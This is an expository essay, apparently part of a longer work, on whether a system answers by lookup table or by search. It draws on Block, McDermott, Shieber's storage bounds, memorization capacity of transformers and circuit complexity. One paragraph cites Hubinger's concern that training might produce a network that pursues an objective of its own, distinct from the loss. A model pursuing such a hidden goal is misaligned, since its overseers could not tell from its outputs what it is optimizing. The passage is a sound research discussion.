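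McDermott's argument depends on there being no plausible step at which the mental states disappear. Even if he is right about mental states, we can say where search disappears. For each board, search disappears at the step that replaces the comparison of moves with a fixed move. In the model of Aunt Bertha, it disappears no later than the step that replaces the code for working out a reply with an instruction to print one. The program as a whole may change gradually because it has so many branches, even though the change within each branch is complete.

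The transformations guarantee only that the program's behavior stays the same. A compiler can correctly replace a calculation with its stored result, even though the calculation no longer happens when the program runs. So if a transformation moves all of the search to construction time, the resulting program does no internal search, however well it plays.

McDermott's best reply is probably that it shouldn't matter when the thinking happened. A chess player who analyzes an opening on Tuesday and plays it from memory on Wednesday still gets credit for the analysis. He could add that the table keeps the results of thinking in the same sense as the model does. After each turn, the table's state corresponds to a state of the model, and he uses this to explain what it means for the table to remember something. The table remembers being asked three arithmetic problems if the model would remember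 them at that point in the conversation. So if the model would have weighed two replies before choosing one, and the judge asked about it afterward, the table would describe weighing them too.

This is a reasonable defense of beliefs and memories, which last from one turn to the next. It doesn't work for search, because the correspondence holds only between turns. The model weighs its replies *during* a turn, and the table has no states that correspond to this weighing. The table would describe a comparison that never took place in that conversation. The chess player also illustrates the distinction, since she searched on Tuesday and only remembered on Wednesday.

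The timing also matters when the rules change. Suppose tic-tac-toe changed so that a player who got three in a row lost. The minimax program would play the new game well as soon as someone swapped the scores for winning and losing. The table would keep giving moves for the old game until someone recomputed its rows.

### Training as a search for parameters

We need to ask what a trained neural network's construction selects, because nobody writes out its answers one by one. The usual training method is *gradient descent*, which adjusts the network's *parameters*, the numbers that determine what output it gives for each input. A *loss function* measures how bad the outputs are on training examples. Gradient descent calculates which small changes to the parameters would reduce the loss, makes them, and repeats this many times.

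The smallest possible system has one parameter, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w*. Suppose we want it to double numbers, and we train it on one example, input 3 with correct output 6. The loss is (3*w* − 6)², whose slope is 18(*w* − 2). If *w* starts at 0 and each step subtracts 0.05 times the slope, *w* takes the values 0, 1.8, 1.98 and 1.998, so each step removes 90 percent of the remaining error. If we stop there and enter 7, the system outputs 13.986.

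Training tried four values of *w* and kept the last. The finished system does one multiplication and makes no comparisons. It also has no stored answer for 7, because training never used that number. So a search during construction can produce a system that neither searches nor looks up its answers when it runs.

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) distinguished two kinds of optimization that are easy to confuse here. A *selection* process can try many options, get feedback on each and output only the final choice. Demski counts gradient descent as selection, although its feedback is imperfect. A *control* process gets only one attempt, and every decision matters. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which must steer toward its target as it flies and can't go back to try another path.

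Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller, because it has to play each real game well and can't take back its moves, but it usually chooses those moves by selection, comparing many possible lines. A missile could steer without selection by using fixed formulas, even if it had a simple model of where its target was going, though Demski was not sure how real missiles work. Demski also notes that people often use selection to design a controller, for example by training a neural network in a physics simulation and then using it to control a robot. Minimax produced the tic-tac-toe table in much the same way.

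Demski offers this as a rough grouping without a precise definition. One proposal is that only the final result matters in selection, whereas every result along the way matters in control. But natural selection looks like a counterexample, since it is clearly selection even though it runs continuously in the real world. Demski also considers whether the terms describe two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system, and ends the post still somewhat confused. None of this affects the narrower point that selection can produce something that does no selecting itself.

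Training can also produce a network that searches, the possibility that concerned Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Hubinger stressed on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the loss function is distinct from any objective such a network pursues. Someone can know the loss function in full and still not know whether the network has an objective of its own or compares options against it.

The loss usually depends only on the network's outputs, so two networks that gave the same outputs on every training example would have the same loss on those examples, even if one compared candidate answers and the other applied a fixed rule. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, builds this into its behavioral selection model, in which training favors patterns of cognition to the extent that they lead to behavior that gets them selected. The model also includes "implicit priors" to account for training reaching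 some patterns more easily than others. Whether training tends to produce networks that search therefore depends partly on which mechanisms gradient descent can easily reach, and the loss function alone doesn't determine that.

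## How many answers a table would have to hold

The second premise of the four-step argument is that a system has too many answers for them to have been stored. The premise is false for tic-tac-toe, where 4,520 rows are enough. It seems obviously true for conversation, but a table could be too big for a disk or too big for the universe, and the difference matters when we ask how much of the table could fit. Several estimates of its size differ greatly because they rest on different assumptions about what a judge might type.

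### Counting conversations

Block gives a count when he answers the objection that his machine is impossibly large. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily," that 10¹⁵ of these also make sense, and that an hour's test uses about 100 of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe.

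This figure includes strings in which the replies have nothing to do with the questions, so the machine's tape would hold fewer strings. The tree-searching version branches only where the judge types, so if the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, its tree has (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ complete branches. Halving the exponent makes the number enormously smaller, but the tree is still far too big to build.

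McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters per turn. With 94 visible characters and the space, that allows about 7.3 × 10⁹⁸⁸ messages, nearly all gibberish. He therefore limits the judge to 85 words per message from a list of the 10,000 most common, plus up to 40 characters for new words such as names and up to 10 punctuation marks. By his "extremely crude" estimate, this leaves 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible messages. The common words alone allow 10,000⁸⁵ = 10³⁴⁰ sequences.

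For comparison, he puts the volume of the observable universe at about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths. The Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ meters, is roughly the scale at which current theories of space stop working. Even with one entry in every cubic Planck length, the universe would not have room for all the replies to the judge's first message.

McDermott gives a total of about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes for a whole interview of 50 exchanges. His own figure of 10³⁶⁷ per turn gives 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, because 367 × 50 = 18,350. The error doesn't affect his argument. He also assumes that each message arrives all at once, because otherwise the table would need a separate entry for every pattern of pauses in the judge's typing. For example, a judge could type "Mary had a little lamb" twice, once slowly and once quickly, and ask which was which.

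The same growth occurs in tasks much simpler than conversation. Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) replies to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written instructions. Levesque changes the task to adding numbers, which is much easier to describe. The book of instructions could then be a table of sums or a short text that teaches addition. For lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, the table needs about 10²⁰⁰ entries. The short text needs only the sums of single digits and the rule for carrying, so a task can require a hopelessly large table and still have a small solution.

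### How long a table could last

We can also fix the size of the store, rather than the length of the test, and ask how long a test the store could cover. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calls this the critical Turing Test length.

Suppose a conversation carries *b* bits of information per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. After *t* seconds it could have gone in 2ᵇᵗ different ways. A table needs at least one bit of storage for each of these, so a store of *S* bits is large enough only while 2ᵇᵗ is no greater than *S*. Taking logarithms gives the longest test the table can cover:

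*t* = log₂(*S*) / *b*

For *b*, Shieber uses Claude Shannon's finding that English carries about one bit per character. The figure is low because much of what people write is predictable. At five characters per word and 200 words per minute, this comes to 16.7 bits per second. For *S*, he imagines storing one bit in every Planck volume of the universe.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, refined the calculation. He gives the universe a radius of half its age in light-years, because nothing outside a region of about that size could have affected one place since the big bang. The store then holds about 4.9 × 10¹⁸³ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 610, and 610 / 16.7 gives 36.6 seconds. (His code uses too many Planck lengths per meter, about 2.6 times the correct number. Correcting this shortens the test by a quarter of a second.)

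A larger universe would hardly help. If the universe were ten times older, its radius would be ten times greater and its volume a thousand times. But log₂(1,000) is only about 10, so the store could cover about 10 more bits of conversation, or 0.6 seconds of speech.

Most of this store would also be useless, because signals from distant entries would arrive after the test had ended. In a test of *t* seconds, only entries within *t* light-seconds can affect the replies. Shrinking the store to a radius of 36.5 light-seconds shortens the test to 27.2 seconds, which shrinks the useful radius again, and repeating these steps converges on 27.1 seconds. This result no longer depends on the age of the universe. The table gives Shieber's results for several stores.

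| Store | Density | Longest test |
|---|---|---|
| The universe | 1 bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| A universe ten times older | 1 bit per Planck volume | 37.2 seconds |
| Everything near enough to send a signal in time | 1 bit per Planck volume | 27.1 seconds |
| A ball the size of the Earth | 1 bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
| A ball one mile in radius | 1 bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
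| A ball one mile in radius | 10¹² bits per cubic centimeter | 5.6 seconds |

The first five results probably overestimate how much a table could hold, because work in quantum gravity suggests that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area rather than its volume. With that limit, the 36.6 seconds fall to 24.5, and the 27.1 seconds to 18.1.

A table filling the universe could cover about 610 bits of conversation, a more informative measure than seconds because it doesn't depend on how fast people talk. At Shannon's rate, this is about 120 words. Block's invented figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences implies 50 bits per sentence, so the table would cover about 12 of his 100 sentences. On McDermott's count, a single message carries over 1,200 bits, so the table couldn't cover even one. In a tree, only the judge's words count toward the 610 bits, so if the judge and the machine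 each talk half the time, the test could last about twice as long as the formula suggests, which is still little more than a minute.

### The test as an interactive proof

A table that could not cover every conversation might still do well in the few that judges hold. To rule this out, Shieber needs a way to infer from a few successful tests how a system would do in the many conversations nobody tried. He borrows one from computer science, the *interactive proof*, in which a verifier asks a prover questions that depend on random choices. If the prover's claim is false, the prover is very unlikely to keep answering correctly.

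His example concerns two large graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. The prover claims that they are different graphs, not the same graph drawn in two ways. The verifier secretly picks one at random, scrambles the positions of its points and asks the prover which one it was. If the graphs are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the scrambled copy contains no clue and the prover can only guess, so the chance of getting *k* answers right in a row is 1 in 2ᵏ.

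Shieber treats the Turing test as a similar check on a general capacity, while saying that he means this as an analogy and not as a formal result. Suppose we credit a machine with the capacity if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of questions. We draw *k* sequences at random and pass the machine if it handles more than three-quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity passes is then less than e^(−*k*/16). For 100 sequences that is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. (For 300, Shieber prints 1 in 10¹⁰, but his formula gives about 1 in 10⁸.)

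A table can pass a fixed list of 1,000 tests by storing the answers to those tests alone. But a machine that passes 1,000 *random* tests can almost certainly handle half of all possible tests, so a table would need half of all the entries. Because the length of test a table can cover grows with the logarithm of its size, halving the entries needed would let it cover tests only about 0.06 seconds longer. Shieber concludes that a machine that keeps passing tests of a minute or more is almost certainly not relying on a table.

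The random draw is the weak point, because no judge picks uniformly from all possible sequences of questions, and most people quizzing a machine would think of similar questions. Shieber points out that judges can also adapt their questions to earlier answers, which could expose a table sooner. Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on how inventive the judges are.

### Can the table be made smaller?

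Block replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, but he also suggests that it might be physically possible. If matter in some part of the universe is infinitely divisible, there would be no limit to how much information a small space there could hold. The tapes might then fit inside a human head, and creatures the size of electrons could do the recording.

Shieber replies that the limit based on surface area would hold however finely matter could be divided. This is a good answer if the limit is correct, but the limit comes from theory, and nobody has tested it by filling a region with information. Block also argues that a machine could break the laws of physics without breaking any law of human psychology. People with minds exactly like ours could live alongside the tiny creatures, so the behavioral definition of intelligence could not be a psychological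 law either. This may protect his argument about intelligence, but it doesn't support the idea that an actual computer might be using a table.

His other suggestions are more practical. The test could use Basic English, which has only 850 words. The programmers could also aim for a machine that does no better than most people, who misread sentences, get bored and "blather on" without listening. A few trees and a bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's might then be enough.

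By a rough calculation from Shieber's formula, an hour's conversation would fit into 610 bits only if the judge were limited to one choice between two options every six seconds. A judge restricted to the 850 words of Basic English would still make far more choices than that. Inattentive replies would help only if the machine could ignore most of what the judge said, and a judge who noticed could ask about it.

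McDermott's first rule excludes the tricks, which would replace parts of the table with some other method. He says anyone who claims to have an almost exhaustive program that passes the test must show that it exists. Block says such tricks "merely postpone, but do not avoid" the explosion in size, but he thinks they might postpone it long enough to imitate human conversation.

### Avoiding an explosion or postponing it

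The difference between avoiding the explosion and postponing it matters for a proposal the philosopher Daniel Dennett made at a conference in 1978, in response to an early version of Block's paper. Newell and Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the resources needed to solve a problem. Dennett proposed adding this requirement to the behavioral definition, so that intelligence would be the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that averts such an explosion.

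Block objects that "averts" could mean either of two things:

- If it means *postpones for long enough*, his machine might count as intelligent, since some version of it might be small enough to pass a reasonable test.
- If it means *avoids altogether*, people might not count as intelligent. Our own minds may use methods whose costs grow exponentially, and succeed only because the problems we face are short.

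He also calls the amendment ad hoc, because someone might always come up with another counterexample that required another amendment.

The second half of the dilemma is convincing. A chess program that looks eight moves ahead uses a method subject to combinatorial explosion, but it would be strange to deny on that ground that it solves chess problems. The first half is weaker because it depends on whether a table could postpone the explosion for long enough. Shieber's figures suggest that a pure table could do so for about a minute at most, even if it filled the whole universe. A version with tricks might last longer, but its success would no longer show what a table alone can do.

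Shieber also rewrites the amendment to avoid the choice. He asks whether a system can respond sensibly to sequences of questions at least as long, in bits, as the logarithm of its own storage. A system with 10¹³ bits of storage, for example, would have to handle more than about 43 bits of conversation, or roughly nine words. People pass this test easily even if their methods would eventually explode, and a complete table fails it as soon as the conversation gets longer than its storage allows. Shieber argues that the condition is not ad hoc, because it is a precise way of requiring that the system not have memorized its responses. However, a judge has to know or assume a limit on the system's storage to apply it.

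Dowe and Hájek made a related proposal in the late 1990s. According to McDermott, they wanted any candidate in a Turing test to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress information about the world. A table of sums compresses nothing, but the rule for carrying replaces a vast number of entries with a few lines. A judge could not check this requirement from the conversation alone and would also need to know the program's size.

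### How much a network can store

We know the size of a trained neural network because we can count its parameters, but it is harder to say how much information those parameters hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* for small *transformers*, the type of network that most language models use.

They trained each network on sequences of *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a language model takes as input. In this experiment the tokens were random, so there was no pattern to learn and a network could predict a sequence only by memorizing it. They then measured how much the trained network would help compress each sequence. If a network gives a sequence a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, for example, a suitable code can write it in 30 bits. If the sequence would take 100 bits without the network, the network has memorized 70 bits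 of it.

Adding up these savings over all the sequences gives how much the network memorized. The researchers repeated the training with larger and larger datasets until this total stopped rising, and took the highest value as the network's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 when the networks stored each parameter in 16 bits and 3.83 when they used 32, so doubling the precision added little. Individual networks ranged from about 2.9 to 4.2. The largest network in this comparison had fewer than 7 million parameters, so applying the figure to one with a trillion assumes that the pattern holds for networks more than 100,000 times larger.

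Other measurements are mostly lower. Allen-Zhu and Li had found about 2 bits per parameter with invented biographical facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this result with the one from Morris and colleagues to suggest a range of 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach as Morris and colleagues with random labels and found only 0.78. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) estimated 0.5 to 1. All of these found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

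Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute that pattern in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* They argue that earlier researchers often trained their networks too briefly and didn't adjust the training settings enough. Allen-Zhu and Li, for instance, measured 1 bit per parameter when a network saw each fact 100 times and 2 bits when it saw each one 1,000 times. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures and looked for the narrowest network that could memorize a set of random facts perfectly. A network's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so capacity grew exponentially with width.

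This result doesn't show that a slightly wider network could hold an enormous table. The experiments covered between 45 and 49,920 facts. The networks also had a separate row of parameters for every person, place or other item in the facts. The number of these rows grew with the number of facts, and Basareh and colleagues report them separately from the rest of the network.

Counting also sets a limit, whatever the training method. A network with *P* parameters of 16 bits each can be in at most 2¹⁶ᴾ states, and each state gives one set of answers. There are 2ᴺ possible lists of *N* yes-or-no answers, so if the network is to be able to store any list we choose, *N* can't be more than 16*P*. Counting the gates in a circuit gives a similar limit. The measured capacities are well below this limit of 16*P*.

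### Two examples with a trillion parameters

Suppose a network with a trillion parameters multiplied ten-digit numbers by looking up stored products. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 × 10¹² bits. A product has up to twenty digits, which take about 66.4 bits to store, so the network has room for at most 5.4 × 10¹⁰ products. There are 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers if we allow leading zeros, so it could store answers for about 5 in every 10 billion pairs. Storing one product for both orders of a pair would double this share, and using all 16 bits of every parameter would multiply it by about 4.5.

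If we drew 100 pairs at random, the chance that the store held even one of them would be about 1 in 18 million. So if the network multiplied most of them correctly, it would have to be using a method that works on pairs it hasn't stored, and ordinary long multiplication would be enough.

The second example uses much smaller answers. Suppose a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens must give a yes-or-no answer to every possible three-token input. There are 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ such inputs, so storing an arbitrary set of answers takes 10¹⁵ bits. A trillion 16-bit parameters hold only 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, less than a sixtieth of that. A table for two-token inputs would take 10¹⁰ bits and fit easily, but language models routinely accept inputs of many thousands of tokens.

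The limit applies when the answers are arbitrary, meaning they follow no pattern, or when a system stores each answer separately without using any pattern. If the right answer is "yes" whenever the first token is a verb, a system can store a list of verbs instead of every answer.

Language models can't store most of their training text word for word either. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about one bit for every 500 tokens. When the researchers trained their own networks on real text, the networks memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data, they memorized less of each passage and began to learn patterns that apply to new text.

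### Partial tables and fresh questions

Despite these limits, a *partial* table can still do well on a particular test. Suppose a published test has 1,000 questions and each answer takes 100 bits to store. The whole answer key is 100,000 bits, which would fit into about 28,000 parameters at the measured rate. A network with a trillion parameters could store it using a negligible share of its capacity. If the key was in the network's training data, a perfect score on that test is therefore almost no evidence of how the network finds its answers.

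Ordinary use can be repetitive too. If half of the questions people ask come from a list of a million common ones, a table with a million entries can answer half of the questions it receives. At 1,000 bits per answer, enough for a paragraph of English at Shannon's rate, the table takes a billion bits, less than a thousandth of the network's capacity. Someone who watched the table answer typical questions might easily conclude that it could answer anything.

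Storage limits are therefore evidence about a real system only when the test questions are new and come from a set much larger than the system could store. The random ten-digit pairs meet both conditions. A reworded version of a familiar question may meet neither, because a system could recognize the old question and return the stored answer. Such a system would do slightly more than a strict lookup table, but it would still be retrieving its answer.

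It also matters who chooses the questions. Shieber describes the "cooked demo," in which the questioner keeps to topics the machine was built to handle. A reader can't tell the transcript from one produced by an honest test. Shieber says the only way to be sure a demonstration isn't cooked is to ask the questions yourself.

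## A fixed network as a circuit

A network may need far less space than a table when its answers follow a pattern. *Circuit complexity*, the study of how many simple operations a function requires, makes this more precise.

A *circuit* is a fixed arrangement of simple gates that computes one function on inputs of one length. Each gate takes one or two bits, from the input or from earlier gates, and outputs one bit. The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates. Its *depth* is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output. Depth measures how long the computation would take if every gate acted as soon as its inputs were ready.

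One forward pass of a trained neural network is a circuit in this sense, because the parameters are constants after training and a computer multiplies and adds with logic gates. Multiplying two 16-bit whole numbers by the schoolbook method takes about 1,400 gates, so a network that uses each of a trillion parameters once needs roughly 10¹⁵ gates. Every input of a given length passes through the same gates.

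A fixed circuit can still search internally. For example, minimax for tic-tac-toe could be built as a circuit, with a block of gates to score each line of play and further blocks to take the maximum or minimum.

### From a table to a circuit

A function with *n* input bits and one output bit has a lookup table with 2ⁿ rows. A *selector* is a block of three gates that uses one bit to choose which of two others to output. We can use the first input bit to select half of the table, the second to select half of what is left, and so on. We don't need selectors for the last bit, because it chooses between two stored answers, and the result is always 0, 1, the bit itself or its opposite.

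For example, suppose the output should be 1 when at least two of three input bits are 1:

| First bit | Second bit | Stored answers when the third bit is 0 and 1 | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | the third bit |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | the third bit |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

The answer is "second AND third" if the first bit is 0 and "second OR third" if it is 1. A selector on the first bit chooses between them, bringing the total to five gates. This method takes at most 3 × (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) gates for n input bits, or about 1.5 × 2ⁿ. For 20 input bits, that is about 1.57 million.

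We can save some of these gates by sharing parts of the circuit. Fixing 17 of the 20 bits leaves a small table of eight answers. The circuit contains 131,072 of these small tables, but only 2⁸ = 256 different ones are possible. Building each one once and reusing it brings the total below 394,000 gates. If the shared tables cover slightly fewer than log₂(*n*) bits, the total is a fixed multiple of 2ⁿ/*n*. In 1958 Oleg Lupanov found a more efficient arrangement, for which the multiple approaches 1 as *n* grows.

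Claude Shannon had already shown that nobody can do much better. According to *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021), his counting argument shows that almost all functions of *n* bits require about 2ⁿ/*n* gates. We can check a rough version for 20 bits. To describe a gate, we name its operation (one of 16) and its two inputs, each of which is an input bit or another gate. In a circuit with 26,214 gates (2²⁰/40), this takes about 33.4 bits per gate, or about 874,500 bits altogether. There are therefore at most 2⁸⁷⁴⁵⁰⁰ such circuits but 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ functions of 20 bits, so fewer than one function in 2¹⁷⁴⁰⁰⁰ has a circuit that small. Ignoring the order in which we list the gates roughly doubles the bound for large *n*.

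Each gate in a circuit of size 2ⁿ/*n* takes about *n* bits to describe, so the whole description takes about 2ⁿ bits, as many as the table. Rewriting an arbitrary table as a circuit therefore saves gates but almost no storage. A circuit much smaller than 2ⁿ/*n* must exploit some structure in the answers. For example, checking whether the number of 1s among 20 bits is odd takes only 19 gates.

### A different circuit for each length

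A circuit handles inputs of one length, so a general method corresponds to a family of circuits, one for each length. The family is *uniform* if a single program can produce the circuit for any length. Circuits for addition are uniform because the rule for carrying is the same however long the numbers are. In *nonuniform* computation, no single program has to produce all the circuits.

An ordinary program can also compute nonuniformly if it receives *advice*, which is extra information that depends only on the input's length, *n*. The class *P/poly* contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve, meaning circuits whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. Equivalently, it contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length.

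These are equivalent because we can convert each into the other. If we have the circuits, the advice can describe the circuit for the current input length, and the program can evaluate its gates in turn. If we have the program and its advice, we can unroll the program's steps into a circuit with the advice built in. McDermott's unrolling of Aunt Bertha became exponentially large because he made a separate branch for every possible input. In a circuit, one block of gates for each step computes the program's next state from any previous state, so the size depends only on the running time and memory.

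With just one bit of advice per input length, circuits can decide a set of strings that no program can decide. If all programs are numbered, one such set consists of the strings of *n* ones for which program *n* eventually halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every *n*. But there is only one string of ones of each length, so one stored bit is enough to record the answer for that length. The circuit for length *n* outputs the stored bit if every input bit is 1, and 0 otherwise, which takes fewer than *n* gates. All of these circuits exist, although no procedure could produce the whole family.

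Training is also a program, so it can't supply the right bit for every input length either. But it can supply information that took an enormous amount of computation to find, and membership in P/poly doesn't limit that amount.

### One random string for every input

Advice can also replace randomness. Suppose a program uses random bits to answer yes-or-no questions, and on any given input it is wrong at most a third of the time. The theorem named after Leonard Adleman is that a fixed string of bits can take the place of the random ones for all inputs of a given length:

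1. *Amplification.* Run the program 13*n* times with fresh random bits and take the majority answer. By a standard inequality, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−13*n*/18), which is less than 1 in 2ⁿ.
2. *Union bound.* There are 2ⁿ possible inputs. The chance that the same random string leads to a wrong answer on *at least one* of them is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which is less than 1.
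3. Some string must therefore give the right answer on every input. Build that string into the circuit.

For 20-bit inputs, this means 260 runs. The chance of a wrong majority is at most about 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ for each input, so the chance that a random string fails on any of the 1,048,576 inputs is at most about 0.56. At least 44 percent of the possible strings therefore work for every input. With 400 runs, more than 99.9 percent do. A suitable string is easy to pick at random, but checking that it never fails might take a very long time.

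The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers is a practical example. It picks a random number, called a base, and uses it in a calculation that every prime passes. An odd composite number fails for at least three-quarters of the bases. Every odd composite number below 2⁶⁴ fails for at least one of the twelve primes from 2 to 37, so storing those twelve bases is enough to test about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ numbers. The program does the same calculation with them for every number it tests, so they are not a table of answers.

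### A solution from yes-or-no answers

In the *satisfiability problem*, we have a formula made of conditions on true-or-false variables and want to know whether any assignment of values meets them all. Finding such an assignment is a search problem. Take three variables, A, B and C, and four conditions:

- not A, or B
- not A, or not B
- A or C
- not B, or not C

Suppose we have a circuit that only decides whether a formula is satisfiable and never outputs an assignment. We can still use it to find one by fixing the variables in turn:

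| Question for the circuit | Reason for the answer | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the formula satisfiable? | One assignment works | Yes | Continue |
| Is it satisfiable with A true? | B would have to be both true and false | No | A is false |
| With A false and B true? | C would have to be both true and false | No | B is false |
| With A and B false and C true? | All four conditions hold | Yes | C is true |

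The procedure never backtracks, because each time it fixes a variable, some choice of values for the remaining variables is certain to satisfy the formula. For a formula with 100 variables, it uses the circuit 101 times, although there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible assignments. We could also connect 101 copies of the circuit in a row, with each answer setting the next variable, to form one larger circuit that outputs a solution.

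The procedure never compares complete solutions, though someone might object that asking about "A true" already proposes a candidate and tests it. It sets A to the circuit's answer, true for yes and false for no. But the decision circuit itself might test all eight assignments in parallel, in which case the search has only moved inside the circuit.

Because each condition in the example mentions just two variables, a program can quickly determine whether the formula is satisfiable. Each condition gives two implications. For example, "not A, or B" means that if A is true then B is true, and also that if B is false then A is false. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, one chain of implications leads from the variable being true to it being false and another leads back. The program can check for these chains in polynomial time without proposing any assignments. So some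 search problems with exponentially many candidates can be solved without exploring the candidates.

Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for conditions with three variables each, but one can count the solutions without listing them all. Under the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), the time needed for formulas made of these conditions grows at least as fast as 2^(*cn*), where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some constant above zero. In October 2026 an OpenAI preprint claimed an algorithm that refutes this hypothesis.

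*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) uses the conditions "A or B" and "B or C" to explain one version of the method. Five of the eight possible assignments of true or false to A, B and C satisfy both. Because the conditions share B, we can't get this number by counting the solutions to each condition separately and multiplying.

The method writes true as 1 and false as 0 and replaces B in the second condition with a blend, (1 − *T*) × B + *T* × C. At *T* = 0 this is the original problem. At *T* = 1 the second condition depends only on C, so the problem splits into two independent parts. "A or B" can be satisfied in three ways and C in one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. For any *T*, the total is 5 − 2*T*. Because this is a straight line, its value and slope at *T* = 1 are enough to recover the count of 5 at *T* = 0.

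A formula is satisfiable if its count of satisfying assignments is not zero, so an algorithm like this could answer every question in the variable-fixing procedure. But it still tries every assignment within each small group of variables, so it avoids only part of the enumeration.

### Why small circuits for satisfiability seem unlikely

Satisfiability belongs to *NP*, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. It is among the hardest problems in NP, because a program can quickly translate any other NP problem into it. If satisfiability had circuits of polynomial size, so would every problem in NP. Nobody has found such circuits or proved that none exist.

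In 1980 Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that if satisfiability has polynomial-size circuits, the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses to its second level. The hierarchy sorts questions by how many times they alternate between "there is" and "for every". "Is there a solution?" is on the first level, "Is there a first move such that, for every reply, I win?" is on the second, and each further alternation adds a level. A collapse would be surprising, because questions with any fixed number of alternations could then be rephrased as second-level questions.

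The proof uses the variable-fixing procedure. Take the statement "for every *x* there is a *y* that satisfies the formula." If small circuits for satisfiability exist, we can replace it with "there is a circuit that, for every *x*, outputs a *y* that satisfies the formula." The same circuit works for every *x*, so "there is" now comes before "for every". We don't have to trust the circuit, because we can check each *y* against the formula. Repeating the switch removes further alternations between "for every" and "there is".

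Most complexity theorists think that the hierarchy does not collapse, so they take the theorem as evidence against small circuits. It doesn't prove that small circuits are impossible, because nobody has ruled out a collapse. A proof that the hierarchy doesn't collapse would also show that P (the class of problems solvable in polynomial time) differs from NP, which is still an open question. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) points out that researchers can't rule out polynomial-size circuits even for NEXP, the much larger exponential-time version of NP.

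### Bounds for particular functions

Shannon's argument shows that most functions are hard, but it doesn't identify one. The lower bounds proved for explicit functions are very weak. A function that depends on all *n* of its input bits needs at least *n* − 1 gates, because each gate combines only two signals. To prove stronger bounds, researchers mostly use *gate elimination*. They fix an input bit so that several gates become unnecessary, then repeat. If every step removes at least three gates, the original circuit had at least about 3*n* gates.

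Norbert Blum reached 3*n* in this way, and no one improved on it for more than thirty years. Li and Yang raised the bound to about 3.1*n* in 2022. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent result by Mishra and Santhanam as about 3.5*n*. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) gives about 4*n* for the same result, apparently a later figure. For 1,000 input bits, 4*n* is 4,000 gates, whereas almost all functions need about 10²⁹⁸. According to *A Variant of the VC-dimension*, the gate elimination arguments behind the bounds just above 3*n* can't reach 5*n*.

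For satisfiability, Yianni and Allahyar prove a lower bound of 17/7 (about 2.4) gates per bit of the formula's description. Their bound is for a particular encoding of formulas with three variables per condition, for which the elementary bound was *n* − 1. So nobody has ruled out that a circuit with a few gates per input bit could decide whether these formulas are satisfiable, though this seems unlikely.

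A larger improvement may be coming. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed a new bound in a long OpenAI preprint on multiplying matrices, published on November 24, 2026. Under the claimed bound, checking a list for duplicates would take at least *n*(log *n*)ᵃ gates for some positive constant *a*, which grows faster than any constant multiple of *n*. Independent specialists had not confirmed the result.

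### Growth rates and a single network

P/poly and the Karp–Lipton theorem concern how circuit size grows as inputs get longer. A real network has one size and accepts inputs up to some maximum length, so we can infer little about it from growth rates. For example, at input length *n* = 10,000, a circuit from an exponentially growing family with 2^(*n*/500) gates has only about a million gates, while one from a polynomial family with *n*⁵ gates has 10²⁰.

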